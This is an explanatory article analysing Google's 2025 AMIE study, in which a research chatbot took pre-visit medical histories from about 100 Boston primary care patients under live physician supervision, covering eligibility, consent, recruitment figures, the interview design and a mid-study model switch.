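# Google's AMIE pre-visit study with real patients: design and physician oversight

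## What AMIE is and how the study came about

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot Google built for research into medical conversations. Between April and November 2025, adults with a new complaint and an upcoming appointment at a Boston primary care practice described their symptoms to it in a text chat, up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked questions, then named some conditions that could explain the problem. A hospital physician watched each chat live over a video call and could stop it. The research team then sent the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician due to see the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that 114 patients started a chat and 100 completed it. The analysis covers the 98 who also attended their appointment. The supervising physicians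 never had to stop a chat under any of the four preset safety criteria.

The researchers use "urgent care visit" to mean any visit to a primary care clinician about a new complaint, according to the registration text in MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*. In the United States the phrase often refers to a walk-in centre. Nobody in the study needed emergency care when they booked.

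### History, diagnosis and plan

A clinician seeing a patient with a sore throat, for example, begins with *history taking*, an interview about when the pain started, whether there is a fever or a cough, whether anyone at home is ill, and which medicines the patient takes. The clinician uses the answers to decide what to ask next. A cough and a runny nose suggest an ordinary virus. Fever and swollen glands without a cough make a streptococcal infection ("strep throat") more likely, so the clinician will want to know more about those symptoms.

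The interview produces a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. For this patient, the list might be viral infection, strep throat and glandular fever, in that order. Because the first entry can easily be wrong, researchers score such lists at several depths. "Top-1" accuracy is the share of cases where the correct diagnosis is first, and "top-3" accuracy is the share where it is among the first three.

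A *management plan* sets out what to do about the patient's condition. Here it could include a throat swab, an antibiotic if the swab shows strep, painkillers in the meantime, and advice to come back if swallowing becomes difficult. Plans are harder to grade than diagnoses. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* that two physicians with the same patient and the same information may reasonably decide differently because they work in different circumstances. For example, a clinic with a laboratory next door can wait for a test result more easily than one without.

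In Boston, AMIE took patients' histories and showed them a list of possible diagnoses. It also wrote a management plan for each case, which only the researchers saw.

### AMIE's record with patient actors

Before the Boston study, Google had compared AMIE with physicians in simulated consultations. The format, called the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, came from medical education, and licensing bodies in many countries use it to examine doctors. A trained actor plays a patient from a prepared scenario, the candidate conducts the consultation, and examiners score it against a rubric.

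Google introduced AMIE in early 2024, and *Nature* published the main diagnostic study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, in 2025. In a randomized, blinded comparison, actors consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians, using 159 scenarios from clinicians in Canada, the United Kingdom and India. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The measures included communication and empathy.

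A second study shifted the focus from diagnosis to treatment over time. Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, each with three visits, with symptoms changing and test results arriving between visits. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult clinical guidelines. Panels of three specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate after the first visit in 95% of scenarios, against 72% for the physicians. The gap was wider, 96% against 62%, for precision of treatment, meaning whether a plan named the drug, dose and duration or just recommended "an antibiotic". Physicians scored slightly higher on a few measures, such as avoiding unnecessary tests at the third visit (90% against 88%), but those differences could easily be chance. Liévin and colleagues concluded that, overall, AMIE was "non-inferior" to the physicians, or no worse, in managing disease.

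The same team tested AMIE and physicians on medicines with a multiple-choice exam, and neither did especially well. With reference material, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and the physicians 47.8%. Both scored below 75% on the easier questions.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes an example of AMIE's plans, written for a fictional patient with headaches and an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. The plan starts with questions and measurements for the visit itself, including blood pressure in both arms. It then lists blood and urine tests for the tumour, a follow-up appointment in one to two weeks, and referral to an endocrinologist and a surgeon if the tests confirm the suspicion. The authors note that the plan leaves out genetic testing and that AMIE could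 have considered explicitly whether the patient's blood pressure was already dangerously high.

These are strong results, but the set-up helped AMIE. The physicians had to work by text chat, which doctors seldom use. Brodeur and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier studies, concede that this does not match real practice. In the disease-management study, the scenarios followed published guidelines, and six of the 15 measures of plan quality concerned the use of guidelines. That version of AMIE was built to search and cite them. Good care in a clinic also depends on other things, such as knowing which test a patient will actually turn up for.

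Another simulated study most resembles the Boston one. AMIE interviewed the actor but gave no medical advice. It passed its differential diagnosis and plan to an overseeing physician, who decided what to do with them. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE did this better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same rules. The Boston researchers kept a physician in charge but relaxed the restriction on advice by letting AMIE tell patients directly what might be wrong with them.

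"AMIE" is the name of a series of systems, so these scores do not all belong to a single product. Google trained the version in the 2025 *Nature* paper partly on simulated consultations between language models, with automated feedback. The disease-management version paired a specially trained conversation model with a separate planning component. The Boston version ran on Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model family of the time, with no extra medical training; its medical behaviour came from instructions and a fixed sequence of conversation phases. In August 2026 Google described a version that conducts video consultations and guides patients through simple physical examinations, again with actors, and said that AMIE remained a research system.

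### What an actor cannot reproduce

A patient actor works from a case written around a diagnosis chosen in advance, and gives out the clues when asked. A real patient doesn't know the diagnosis and may not know which details are clues, and sometimes the clinician never finds out the diagnosis either because the symptoms go away.

Brodeur and colleagues list other things that scripts capture poorly: anxiety, different ways of talking, uneven familiarity with medicine and computers, and complaints ranging from trivial to pressing. Several of these appeared in Boston. Only 55% of the 98 patients in the analysis said they felt extremely confident filling in medical forms on their own, the study's marker of high health literacy. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed much longer. Some typed slowly, and many had long medication lists and complicated histories to get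 through.

Two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The study excluded both topics, so neither patient could continue. This situation is familiar to clinic staff but would be unlikely to arise with actors following a script.

There was also some reason to expect AMIE to do worse outside the simulation. In the supplement to their June 2026 paper, Liévin and colleagues cite automated tests in which general-purpose language models diagnosed far less accurately when they had to gather the facts by conversation than when they read a complete written case. Real conversations are messier than simulated ones. The Boston patients rated AMIE's conversation mostly favourably, but somewhat lower than actors had in earlier studies, most clearly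 on trust. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the limits of simulated consultations may explain the difference.

A chatbot that misleads real patients can harm them, which is not a risk when the patients are played by actors. For example, a patient who reads that their chest pain is probably a pulled muscle might cancel the appointment.

### Timeline, partners and funding

On 10 December 2024, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) announced in *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* that Google would test AMIE in collaboration with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Teams from Google Research, Google DeepMind and Google for Health took part. The hospital supplied the clinic, the patients and the supervising physicians.

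The hospital registered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register, under the number NCT06911398. Registration commits researchers to their main outcomes before they know the results. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that copies registry records, the hospital submitted the record on 9 March 2025, about three weeks before the first participant on 2 April, and it became public on 4 April. The official title, reproduced in ClinicalTrialsFind's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, is more modest than most of the later publicity and refers to AMIE's ability to take "an initial triage history" before a visit.

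Brodeur and colleagues report that the study ran from April to November 2025. The registry gives a later end date for the primary outcomes, 5 January 2026, possibly because the researchers followed patients' records for eight weeks after each visit.

The preprint, a version released before journal acceptance, came out in March 2026. On 11 March, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) presented the results on Google's research blog in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* and called the study the company's first step beyond synthetic scenarios. The disease-management paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 June, although Brodeur and colleagues had already cited that work as earlier research in March.

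*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed paper in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) repeats the earlier figures of 114 patients at the start, 98 who finished both chat and appointment, and no safety stops. The headline of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), makes only a tentative claim. The study had no comparison group, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had acknowledged in March that it could not show how much AMIE improves on a clinic's usual routine.

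Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the research. The hospital was the registered lead sponsor, meaning the organization responsible for the study regardless of who funds it. Of the preprint's 48 authors, 33 list a Google affiliation, and Alphabet employees may own shares in the company, according to the declaration of interests. Adam Rodman, one of five authors who share credit for leading the work, is listed under both the hospital and Google and was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

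Company funding is common in medical research and does not make the counts of patients or stopped chats less reliable, but it deserves more attention where a result depends on somebody's judgement. Rodman sat on the panel of three internists who determined each patient's final diagnosis from the records, without seeing AMIE's output, and was then one of the two physicians who judged how closely AMIE's lists matched those diagnoses.

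## The clinic, the patients and their consent

### A large teaching practice

The study took place at Healthcare Associates, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. Brodeur and colleagues report that the practice has 56 attending physicians (fully trained doctors with final responsibility for a patient's care), 110 residents (doctors still training in internal medicine) and 15 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe).

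The practice belongs to a hospital and does the everyday work of a general practice, but with 181 clinicians it is far larger than most. Live Well News places the study at "a Boston hospital", and Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, written for a British audience, places it at "a GP clinic". Both descriptions are fair.

Every participant had a regular clinician at the practice, but if that person was unavailable, the patient saw whoever had an opening. Some clinicians were therefore probably meeting the patient for the first time. A history taken in advance is likely to be more useful to them than to a doctor who has known the patient for years.

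### Who could take part

Patients had to be at least 18, already registered with the practice, and booked for an urgent care visit, in person or remotely, about a single complaint. The clinic's triage staff had to have already judged that the problem was not an emergency. Patients also needed a record listing English as their primary language, an active account on the clinic's online portal, and a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health.

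Brodeur and colleagues explain three of these rules. The pregnancy rule came from constraints set by the hospital's ethics board. They left out mental health complaints because no earlier study had validated AMIE on them, even with actors. Patients needed a computer because the supervising physician followed the chat through screen sharing.

The researchers don't explain the other rules, but their purposes are fairly obvious. An emergency can't wait for a chat and an appointment several days later. A single complaint gives AMIE one problem to explore and the researchers one final diagnosis to compare later with AMIE's list. Established patients have records at the clinic, which the researchers needed for the eight-week follow-up. Adults can consent for themselves, and the supervising physicians were all internists, who treat adults. With chats in English, the supervising physician could follow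 each message as it appeared, and the treating clinician could read the transcript without a translator. Patients needed portal access because the invitation came through the portal.

The public registration differs from the paper in some details. The copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that reproduces registry records, also excludes follow-up visits and visits "to establish care", meaning a new patient's first appointment. It does not mention the portal or the computer. Its pregnancy rule excludes only visits related to pregnancy, whereas Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with a known pregnancy whatever the reason for the visit. A pregnant woman with a sprained wrist could have joined under the registered rule but not under the one in the paper.

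### Invitation, payment and consent

A research coordinator screened patients every day. Eligible patients received an information sheet through the portal. It described the risks and stated that their decision would not affect their care or their access to it. The assurance mattered because the invitation came from their own clinic while they were unwell and waiting to be seen, so some might have worried that they would lose their appointment if they said no.

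The research team then phoned the patients, and those who agreed received an online consent form, which both the patient and a research assistant signed. Patients also signed an authorization under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which generally requires written permission before researchers can use a person's identifiable medical information. The team kept the forms in REDCap, a widely used research database that logs every change to the data. Once a patient had signed, staff scheduled the chat.

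The researchers first offered patients $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview. Recruitment was slower than expected, so they raised the payments to $50 midway through the study. That is still modest for an online session with a doctor watching and three surveys. But the recruitment figures are a poor guide to how many patients would use a tool like AMIE in ordinary care, because those patients would not be paid and might not have to set up a video call first.

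Brodeur and colleagues decided in advance to stop recruiting when 200 patients had consented or 100 had completed a chat, whichever came first. They chose these numbers to suit the clinic's patient volume and to make the study similar in size to earlier ones with actors. The registration gives a similar target of 100 to 200 patients but sets the stopping point at "saturation of different diagnoses", which presumably means when new patients no longer bring new kinds of problem. This is vaguer than a fixed count and harder for outsiders to check. After a pilot phase with the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review the data, then continued without changing the protocol.

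Clinicians also had to consent, since the researchers sent them material about their patients and asked for their opinions of it. The researchers approached some of the clinicians who saw urgent care patients as part of their normal work. These clinicians could consent in person or electronically, and those who did so electronically received a sheet describing the study's purpose, safety criteria and compensation.

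Seventy-seven clinicians agreed to take part: 11 attending physicians, 61 residents and 5 nurse practitioners. That is about a fifth of the practice's attendings, just over half of its residents and a third of its nurse practitioners. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had appointments with attendings, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. The 11 attendings therefore averaged between five and six patients each, while most of the residents who consented can't have had any. As a result, much of what the study found about clinicians' experience comes from a small group of senior doctors.

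### Ethics approval and patient data

The study was approved by the Committee on Clinical Investigations, the institutional review board of the hospital that ran it. In the United States, these ethics committees review research on people, weighing the risks to participants and checking that the consent process is fair. Large American medical centres commonly have their own boards.

AMIE had only what patients typed, not their medical records, but the chats still contained sensitive medical information protected by privacy law. The hospital first stored the transcripts in its own secure cloud storage. Before anything went to Google for analysis, a member of the hospital's team manually removed identifying details from every transcript.

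The team followed the "Safe Harbor" method in the HIPAA rules, which lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and most dates more precise than a year. Identifiers are harder to remove from chat text than from a table, where whole columns can be deleted, because a patient might mention a daughter's name or an employer in a sentence about back pain.

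A second check was therefore sensible, and Adam Rodman, who was affiliated with both the hospital and Google, audited the transcripts before the hospital transferred them to Google. An auditor with no connection to Google would have been more independent, although nothing in the paper suggests that identifying details remained in the transcripts.

Despite these precautions, fewer than half of the patients felt that the chatbot would keep their information confidential. Removing names also leaves the medical story intact, since researchers need it for their study. The preprint does not offer the transcripts to other researchers, which protects the patients but prevents outsiders from judging the chats for themselves.

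### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

During the study period, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits. The table shows how many patients reached each stage, with percentages calculated from the counts in the preprint.

| Stage | Number | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled | 1,452 | 100% |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 9.6% |
| Patients who started a chat | 114 | 7.9% |
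| Patients who completed a chat | 100 | 6.9% |
| Patients who also attended the visit and were analysed | 98 | 6.7% |

The largest loss of patients after the phone call came before the chat with AMIE. Of the 140 patients, 20 never completed the consent form, and six completed it but did not attend the chat.

Of the 114 patients who started, 14 did not finish. Five chats failed because of faults in the study's system. Another seven ended because of technical problems on the patient's side or departures from the study protocol, which Brodeur and colleagues count together. The other two were the patients whose real concerns, pregnancy and mental health, did not match their records, so the daily screening could not have caught them.

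The completion rate was 87.7%, and most of the failures were technical or procedural rather than medical. In their discussion, Brodeur and colleagues write that roughly 7% of enrolled patients could not complete the study because of device problems. That figure is slightly too high, since seven out of 114 is 6%, and some of those seven may have been protocol deviations. The researchers suspect, however, that the real barrier is larger, because people without a suitable computer never reached the chat stage. Supervising physicians also reported that many patients needed considerable help with setup.

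#### Did the study enrol 10% of visits?

Brodeur and colleagues also state that the study enrolled "approximately 10%" of all urgent care visits. Only the 140 patients who agreed by phone come close to that share, but they had not yet signed anything, and 26 of them never started a chat. The share is just under 8% if enrolment means signing the form and starting the chat, and about 7% if it means completing the chat.

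Live Well News reports that 114 patients enrolled, whereas a later copy of the registry record, *A Prospective Cohort Study of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer's Ability*, lists an enrolment of 100. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The difference between 7% and 10% matters because the researchers cite the figure just before arguing that the participants resembled the clinic's other patients closely enough to suggest that the results generalize. Even on the most generous count, more than nine in ten visits contributed no participant. None of these percentages measures how willing patients were, because the 1,452 visits include people whom the entry rules barred.

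#### The two missed appointments

Two patients completed the chat but did not attend the appointment. One had booked a telehealth visit but was outside Massachusetts when it was due. State law requires patients to be in Massachusetts for such a visit, so the clinic cancelled it. The other patient's symptoms had gone away.

Although there were only two such cases, they deserve a close look because a chatbot's reassurance could keep someone from a visit they need. The cancelled telehealth visit had nothing to do with AMIE. The second case is less clear, because a patient who feels better and has also read a reassuring explanation may stay home for either reason or both. According to their records, both patients later saw their primary care clinician and were not harmed by missing the appointment.

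### How participants compared with the clinic's other patients

The clearest difference between the participants and the clinic's patients as a whole is age. Of the 98 patients in the analysis, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or over, and 10% gave no age range, mostly because they had skipped the survey. Across the clinic, patients over 60 accounted for more than half of urgent care visits. The missing answers can't explain the gap, because even if everyone who gave no age range was 50 or over, that group would make up only 49% of participants.

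Part of the gap may arise because the clinic's figures count visits rather than patients, so an older person who came in three times during the study counts three times there but only once as a participant. The computer requirement probably explains more of the gap, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, the study had relatively few of the older patients whose histories take the most work to collect.

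The participants were much more like the clinic's other patients in sex and in the share who were White. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of urgent care visits, while White patients made up 49% of participants and 52% of visits. The participant figures are percentages of all 98 patients, including eight who skipped the survey. Among the 90 who answered it, about 74% were women and 53% were White, which narrows both gaps. Of the 98, 26% identified as Black or African American, 8% as Hispanic or Latino and 5% as Asian.

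The survey only partly supports the idea that the study attracted people who already liked chatbots. Of the participants, 37% used a chatbot several times a week, and 38% used one less than once a month or never. About a quarter had already asked a chatbot about their own health. Slightly under half gave themselves the highest rating for technical skills such as setting up a video call without help. There are no matching figures for the clinic's other patients, so we can't tell whether participants were unusually comfortable with technology. Brodeur and colleagues also say the study may have attracted people who were especially engaged in their own care.

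#### What was wrong with them

The mix of medical problems also differed. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the diagnoses of participants, and those from all new urgent care visits in the same period, into categories from a family medicine teaching guide. These are the largest categories, along with some of the widest gaps:

| Category | Participants | All urgent care visits |
|---|---|---|
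| Upper respiratory, ear, nose and throat | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Skin lesions, rashes and bites | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Low back or neck pain | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Joint pain and injury | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Abdominal pain and digestive symptoms | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Medication effects and reactions | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Metabolic and hormonal conditions | 0% | 6.4% |
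| Other, including rare or complex conditions | 8.2% | 20.5% |

With only 98 patients, one case changes a percentage by about one point, so most of the small differences mean little. The differences in the last two rows are harder to dismiss. If participants had matched the clinic, about six would have had a metabolic or hormonal condition, but none did, and about 20 would have been in the "other" category, but only eight were.

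Some of this gap may come from how the diagnoses were recorded. A panel reviewed the participants' records to determine their final diagnoses, while the clinic's wider figures probably received less scrutiny. But the entry rules would also tend to produce a gap, since someone with a complex condition is less likely to arrive with a single, clear complaint. If the gap is real, AMIE had easier cases to diagnose than the clinic usually sees, and it might be less accurate with a typical week's patients.

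The study excluded mental health complaints, but one participant's diagnosis fell under depression and anxiety. The exclusion applied to the reason for the visit, and a patient who books an appointment about palpitations, for example, can turn out to have anxiety.

#### Whom the rules left out

Several groups could not take part, including patients whose main language isn't English, and some of these groups might benefit a lot from a well-designed pre-visit chat. The study's survey listed Spanish, Mandarin, Portuguese, Cape Verdean, French, Haitian Creole and Russian as languages a participant might speak at home. A chatbot that works in a patient's own language could help someone who struggles to explain symptoms in English, but the study provides no evidence on whether AMIE can do that safely.

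The study also excluded people who go online only by phone. This rule came from the method of supervision, so a later version of AMIE might not need it. The rule excluded people who could not afford a computer or had never learned to use one, as well as anyone without a portal account.

For medical reasons, the study left out pregnant patients, people seeking help with their mental health, people with several complaints at once, and people whom triage staff had sent to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that no participant needed emergency care, so nobody yet knows how well AMIE would handle such a case with a real patient. The study may also have missed patients whom the clinic could see within a few hours, because the researchers needed time to send the invitation, phone the patient, collect a signature and arrange a chat that a physician could watch.

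## How AMIE interviewed patients

At the start of the study, AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brodeur and colleagues guided the model with *prompts*, written instructions that the software sends to it along with the conversation, and did not fine-tune it on medical examples. They write in their discussion that AMIE "has been trained" to recommend emergency care where needed, but this presumably refers to the prompts or to earlier versions of the system.

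The team adapted the prompts to a pre-visit interview using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients. It has not released the prompts or code. Brodeur and colleagues explain that the software depends on Google's internal tools and that unmonitored medical use could be unsafe. Other researchers can use the same Gemini models through Google's cloud service, but they can't rebuild the exact system the Boston patients used.

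### The running notes

The study built on an earlier version of AMIE, which Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*. In that version, software around the model kept notes on the patient and controlled which part of the consultation came next. The researchers thought a sophisticated prompt alone might achieve much of this, but expected explicit notes to make the conversation easier to control and the reasoning more dependable.

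In Boston, AMIE kept four sets of notes and updated them throughout the chat: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. These notes shaped its next question. For example, if asthma was a possible diagnosis and the summary didn't mention wheezing, AMIE might ask about it. Gemini's "Thinking" mode was on, so the model wrote out intermediate reasoning between the patient's messages. The researchers kept this reasoning for analysis but did not send it to the treating clinicians, largely because it was too long to read before a visit.

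Saab and colleagues tested the approach in simulated consultations by comparing the full system with the same model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) working from instructions alone. The full system ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. It did so in 98% of cases built around clinical documents, against 89% for the model alone, and the figures were 84% against 75% in one set of skin cases and 28% against 20% in cases built around ECGs. Both versions rarely invented facts, though the full system's rate was sometimes higher. These results are modest evidence that the notes help, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote the patient scenarios and graded the results. The test also used an older model and cases with images, which the Boston patients could not send.

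### Five phases, with an invented patient

The earlier version had three phases: history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. The Boston team expanded these to five by making the opening of the chat and the checking of diagnoses separate phases with their own prompts. Brodeur and colleagues describe what AMIE does in each phase but say little about what makes it move to the next. The rules for moving on described here therefore come mostly from Saab and colleagues, and the Boston rules may have differed in detail.

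The patient in this example is invented. She is 52 and has booked a visit about a cough.

AMIE starts *intake* with no record of the patient. It greets her and asks for basic details, such as her age, and what the problem is. She types that she has had a dry cough for three weeks. Neither paper specifies when intake ends, but its purpose is fulfilled once the notes contain her details and main complaint.

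During *history taking*, AMIE starts from that complaint and asks about other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, revising its notes as she answers. It also begins a list of possible diagnoses, which she can't see yet. For a dry cough, the list might include the after-effects of a cold, asthma, acid reflux, and mucus dripping from the nose into the throat. When AMIE asks about medicines, she mentions lisinopril, a blood pressure tablet she started five weeks ago. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough, so it goes to the top of the list. In the design by Saab and colleagues, the model checks in a separate request whether the notes contain enough for a reasonable differential diagnosis. If not, AMIE asks about the remaining gaps before moving on.

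In the next phase, called *diagnostic validation*, AMIE tests its provisional list by asking questions whose answers would favour one diagnosis over another, such as whether she wheezes or gets heartburn. She says no to both. AMIE then summarizes what she has told it, including that the cough began two weeks after the new tablet and that she had not been ill beforehand, and asks for corrections. She had a cold just before the cough started, but hadn't counted it as an illness when AMIE asked. She corrects the summary, and the after-effects of a cold move up the list. The model runs another check to decide when the list has enough support to show her.

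AMIE then uses the corrected summary and revised list to *deliver the assessment*. It tells her that possible causes include the tablet and the recent cold, explains why each might fit, and adds that these are possibilities to discuss with her clinician. When she asks what might happen next, AMIE replies that the clinician may want to discuss a different blood pressure medicine or a chest X-ray. The chat moves to its last phase once AMIE has presented the list and answered her question.

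In the *wrap-up*, she asks her remaining questions. AMIE checks that she has understood, and she remembers wheezing after running for a bus last week. AMIE moves asthma up the list and tells her so. According to Brodeur and colleagues, this phase continues until the patient chooses to finish. AMIE then writes a summary of the conversation for the treating clinician.

The notes also let the researchers track AMIE's list of possible diagnoses through the real chats, with Gemini 2.5 Pro grading the list after each exchange. In 55 chats, the first diagnosis on the final list was correct or very close, and the researchers compared these with the rest. In the 55 successful chats, the list was accurate early on and improved with further questions. In the others, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start, which Brodeur and colleagues liken to *premature closure*, a physician's tendency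 to settle on a diagnosis too early. Part of this difference is automatic, because the researchers grouped the chats by the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups. Its confidence is therefore a poor sign that it has asked enough questions, which is a weakness in a system that decides when to stop asking and present a list. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies in which physicians' confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy.

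### What patients saw

Patients saw AMIE's questions, its summary of their answers, and the possible diagnoses with their disclaimers. If they asked, they also saw next steps that their clinician might want to discuss. The researchers withheld the management plan to compare later with the clinicians' plans.

This was more cautious than the earlier version, which gave the actors a plan with recommended tests and treatments. Brodeur and colleagues say they explicitly instructed AMIE to leave treatment plans and decisions to the clinician. But the separation is less strict than it sounds, because their description of the fourth phase includes "management options to consider", and the invented patient has already learned that her clinician may change her tablet. She might stop taking it before the visit. The disclaimers reduce that risk, and the debrief after the chat let a physician correct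 such a misunderstanding.

### How the chat differed from a questionnaire

AMIE wrote its questions during the chat, based on the patient's earlier answers and the gaps in its notes. By contrast, the paper or online questionnaires that clinics often use before a visit have either the same questions for everyone or preset branches based on the symptoms a patient ticks.

In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI tools for patient intake, Sorin and Klang (2026) see an advantage in letting patients describe a problem before choosing a category for it. Someone who reports dizziness may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness, and a follow-up question can establish which. A form can include that question only if its designer anticipated the need for it.

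Some of the 20 patients who gave interviews liked the idea that their clinician would receive a specific description of the problem instead of the usual checklist. Supervising physicians noticed that AMIE could bring an unfocused account back to the important details.

Because AMIE writes its questions during the conversation, a clinic can't check them all beforehand, as it could with a form. AMIE may also skip a topic that a form would always include. In 43 of the 98 analysed chats, it left out family history, although the physicians who later rated those chats considered the omission acceptable.

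Patients could catch mistakes in AMIE's summary, but Sorin and Klang warn that a patient's approval does not prove every detail is right. They recommend that researchers check whether patients make corrections and whether those corrections reach the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how often patients corrected AMIE. Sorin and Klang also suggest asking early what else is troubling the patient and which concern matters most. The Boston study accepted only people with a single complaint, so it offers little evidence on how AMIE handles several.

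### What AMIE lacked

AMIE ran as a separate web application with no connection to the clinic's health records, so it could not look up past diagnoses, test results or prescriptions. In the invented case, AMIE learned about the tablet only because the patient remembered it, but her clinician could have found it in her record. Sorin and Klang argue that patients shouldn't have to type out a medication list the clinic already has, and could confirm any changes instead. That might have shortened chats with the older Boston patients who had long medication lists.

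AMIE could not examine anyone, either. A clinician who listens to the invented patient's chest might hear a wheeze that she hasn't noticed. Back, neck and joint problems made up nearly a quarter of the participants' diagnoses, and clinicians often want to test movement or find exactly where it hurts in such cases.

Patients in the Boston study typed to AMIE and could not speak to it or send it pictures, although about 13 of the 98 had a skin lesion, rash or bite. The version that Saab and colleagues tested could ask for a photograph of a rash, then for another from a different angle or in better light. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam add that the Boston version could not see a patient's general appearance, from which a clinician can tell at a glance that someone is seriously unwell. Google's later video version, which Palepu (2026) presents in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates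 real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, begins to address this gap.

Brodeur and colleagues think the missing information helps explain why AMIE generally listed more diagnoses than the clinicians did. With less information, there was reason to keep more possibilities open.

### A different model after 50 chats

AMIE became slow to respond because the research infrastructure was short of computing power, so after 50 completed chats the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter and faster model. Brodeur and colleagues report that this reduced the delays with "only minimal expected degradation in performance", but they give no measurements to support that expectation. They already had simulated patients on which they could have compared the two models.

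About half of the 100 completed chats therefore ran on each model. The preprint combines the two sets of chats in its results on safety, diagnosis and conversation quality. The only safety review it describes came after the first ten patients, when AMIE still ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Live Well News's summary of the *Lancet* version also gives totals for the whole study, so it is unclear whether the journal paper reports results for each model separately.

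Patients had the same protection after the switch, since a physician still watched every chat. But the switch makes it unclear which system the results describe. The model produced AMIE's notes, questions and diagnoses, so replacing it could have changed all of them, even with identical prompts. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases overall, but that could mean 90% with each model or, for example, 96% with one and 84% with the other. None of the 100 chats had a safety stop, but each model handled only about 50 of them, so the evidence about either one is weaker.

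Separate results for each model would be of limited help because, with about 50 patients per model, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. The two groups of patients may also have differed, because the researchers raised the payments for taking part midway through the study. It would have been better to test both models on the same simulated patients before the switch, then pause again after the new model's first ten patients.

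## How physicians watched each chat

Because patients took part remotely, the physician watching each chat, whom Brodeur and colleagues call the "AI supervisor", followed it over a video call.

### From login to debrief

The patient joined a secure video call, logged in to AMIE's web page with a study-specific username and password, and shared the screen with the supervising physician. The physician then turned off the camera and microphone, and the patient started typing.

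From then on, the patient could not see or hear the physician but knew that someone was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have affected what patients typed. For example, patients may have been less inclined to confront AMIE with something they had read online about their condition, which can push a language model towards unsafe advice. Some may also have been more guarded about embarrassing symptoms.

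The physician stayed on the call throughout and watched the patient's own screen, so the two of them read AMIE's messages at the same time. The physician could react to a dangerous message within seconds but couldn't prevent the patient from seeing it. The physician could end the chat, speak to the patient and let the chat continue, or save a comment for afterwards. In a handful of cases, supervising physicians commented without stopping the chat.

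After the chat, the physician returned to the same call for the debrief. The physician's instructions were to address the patient's concerns, clarify anything confusing, and correct errors, including "hallucinations" (statements made up by a language model). For example, the physician could tell the invented patient with the cough to keep taking her blood pressure tablet until her appointment, and explain which symptoms would mean going to hospital sooner. A debrief followed every completed chat, so no patient was supposed to be left with only AMIE's account of the problem before the visit.

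This was a sensible protection, but it makes some of the study's other results harder to interpret. Patients filled in their survey about AMIE after the debrief, and its comment box covered the debrief and the chatbot together, so a patient who had just spoken to a friendly doctor may have given the chatbot some of the credit. Similarly, patients who arrived at the clinic well prepared had already discussed their symptoms with a physician as well as with AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues don't report how long the debriefs lasted, or whether the supervising physicians passed on their spoken corrections to the treating clinician, who received the text of the chat.

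Last, the physician filled in a short survey on whether there had been a safety interruption and, if so, what type. The supervising physicians completed it every time, so no stopped chats are missing from the count. By comparison, response rates were about 90% for each of the patient surveys and 61% for the treating clinicians' survey. Because the physicians' survey asked about interruptions, it was less suited to recording small mistakes that the physician noticed and corrected in the debrief.

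### The supervising physicians

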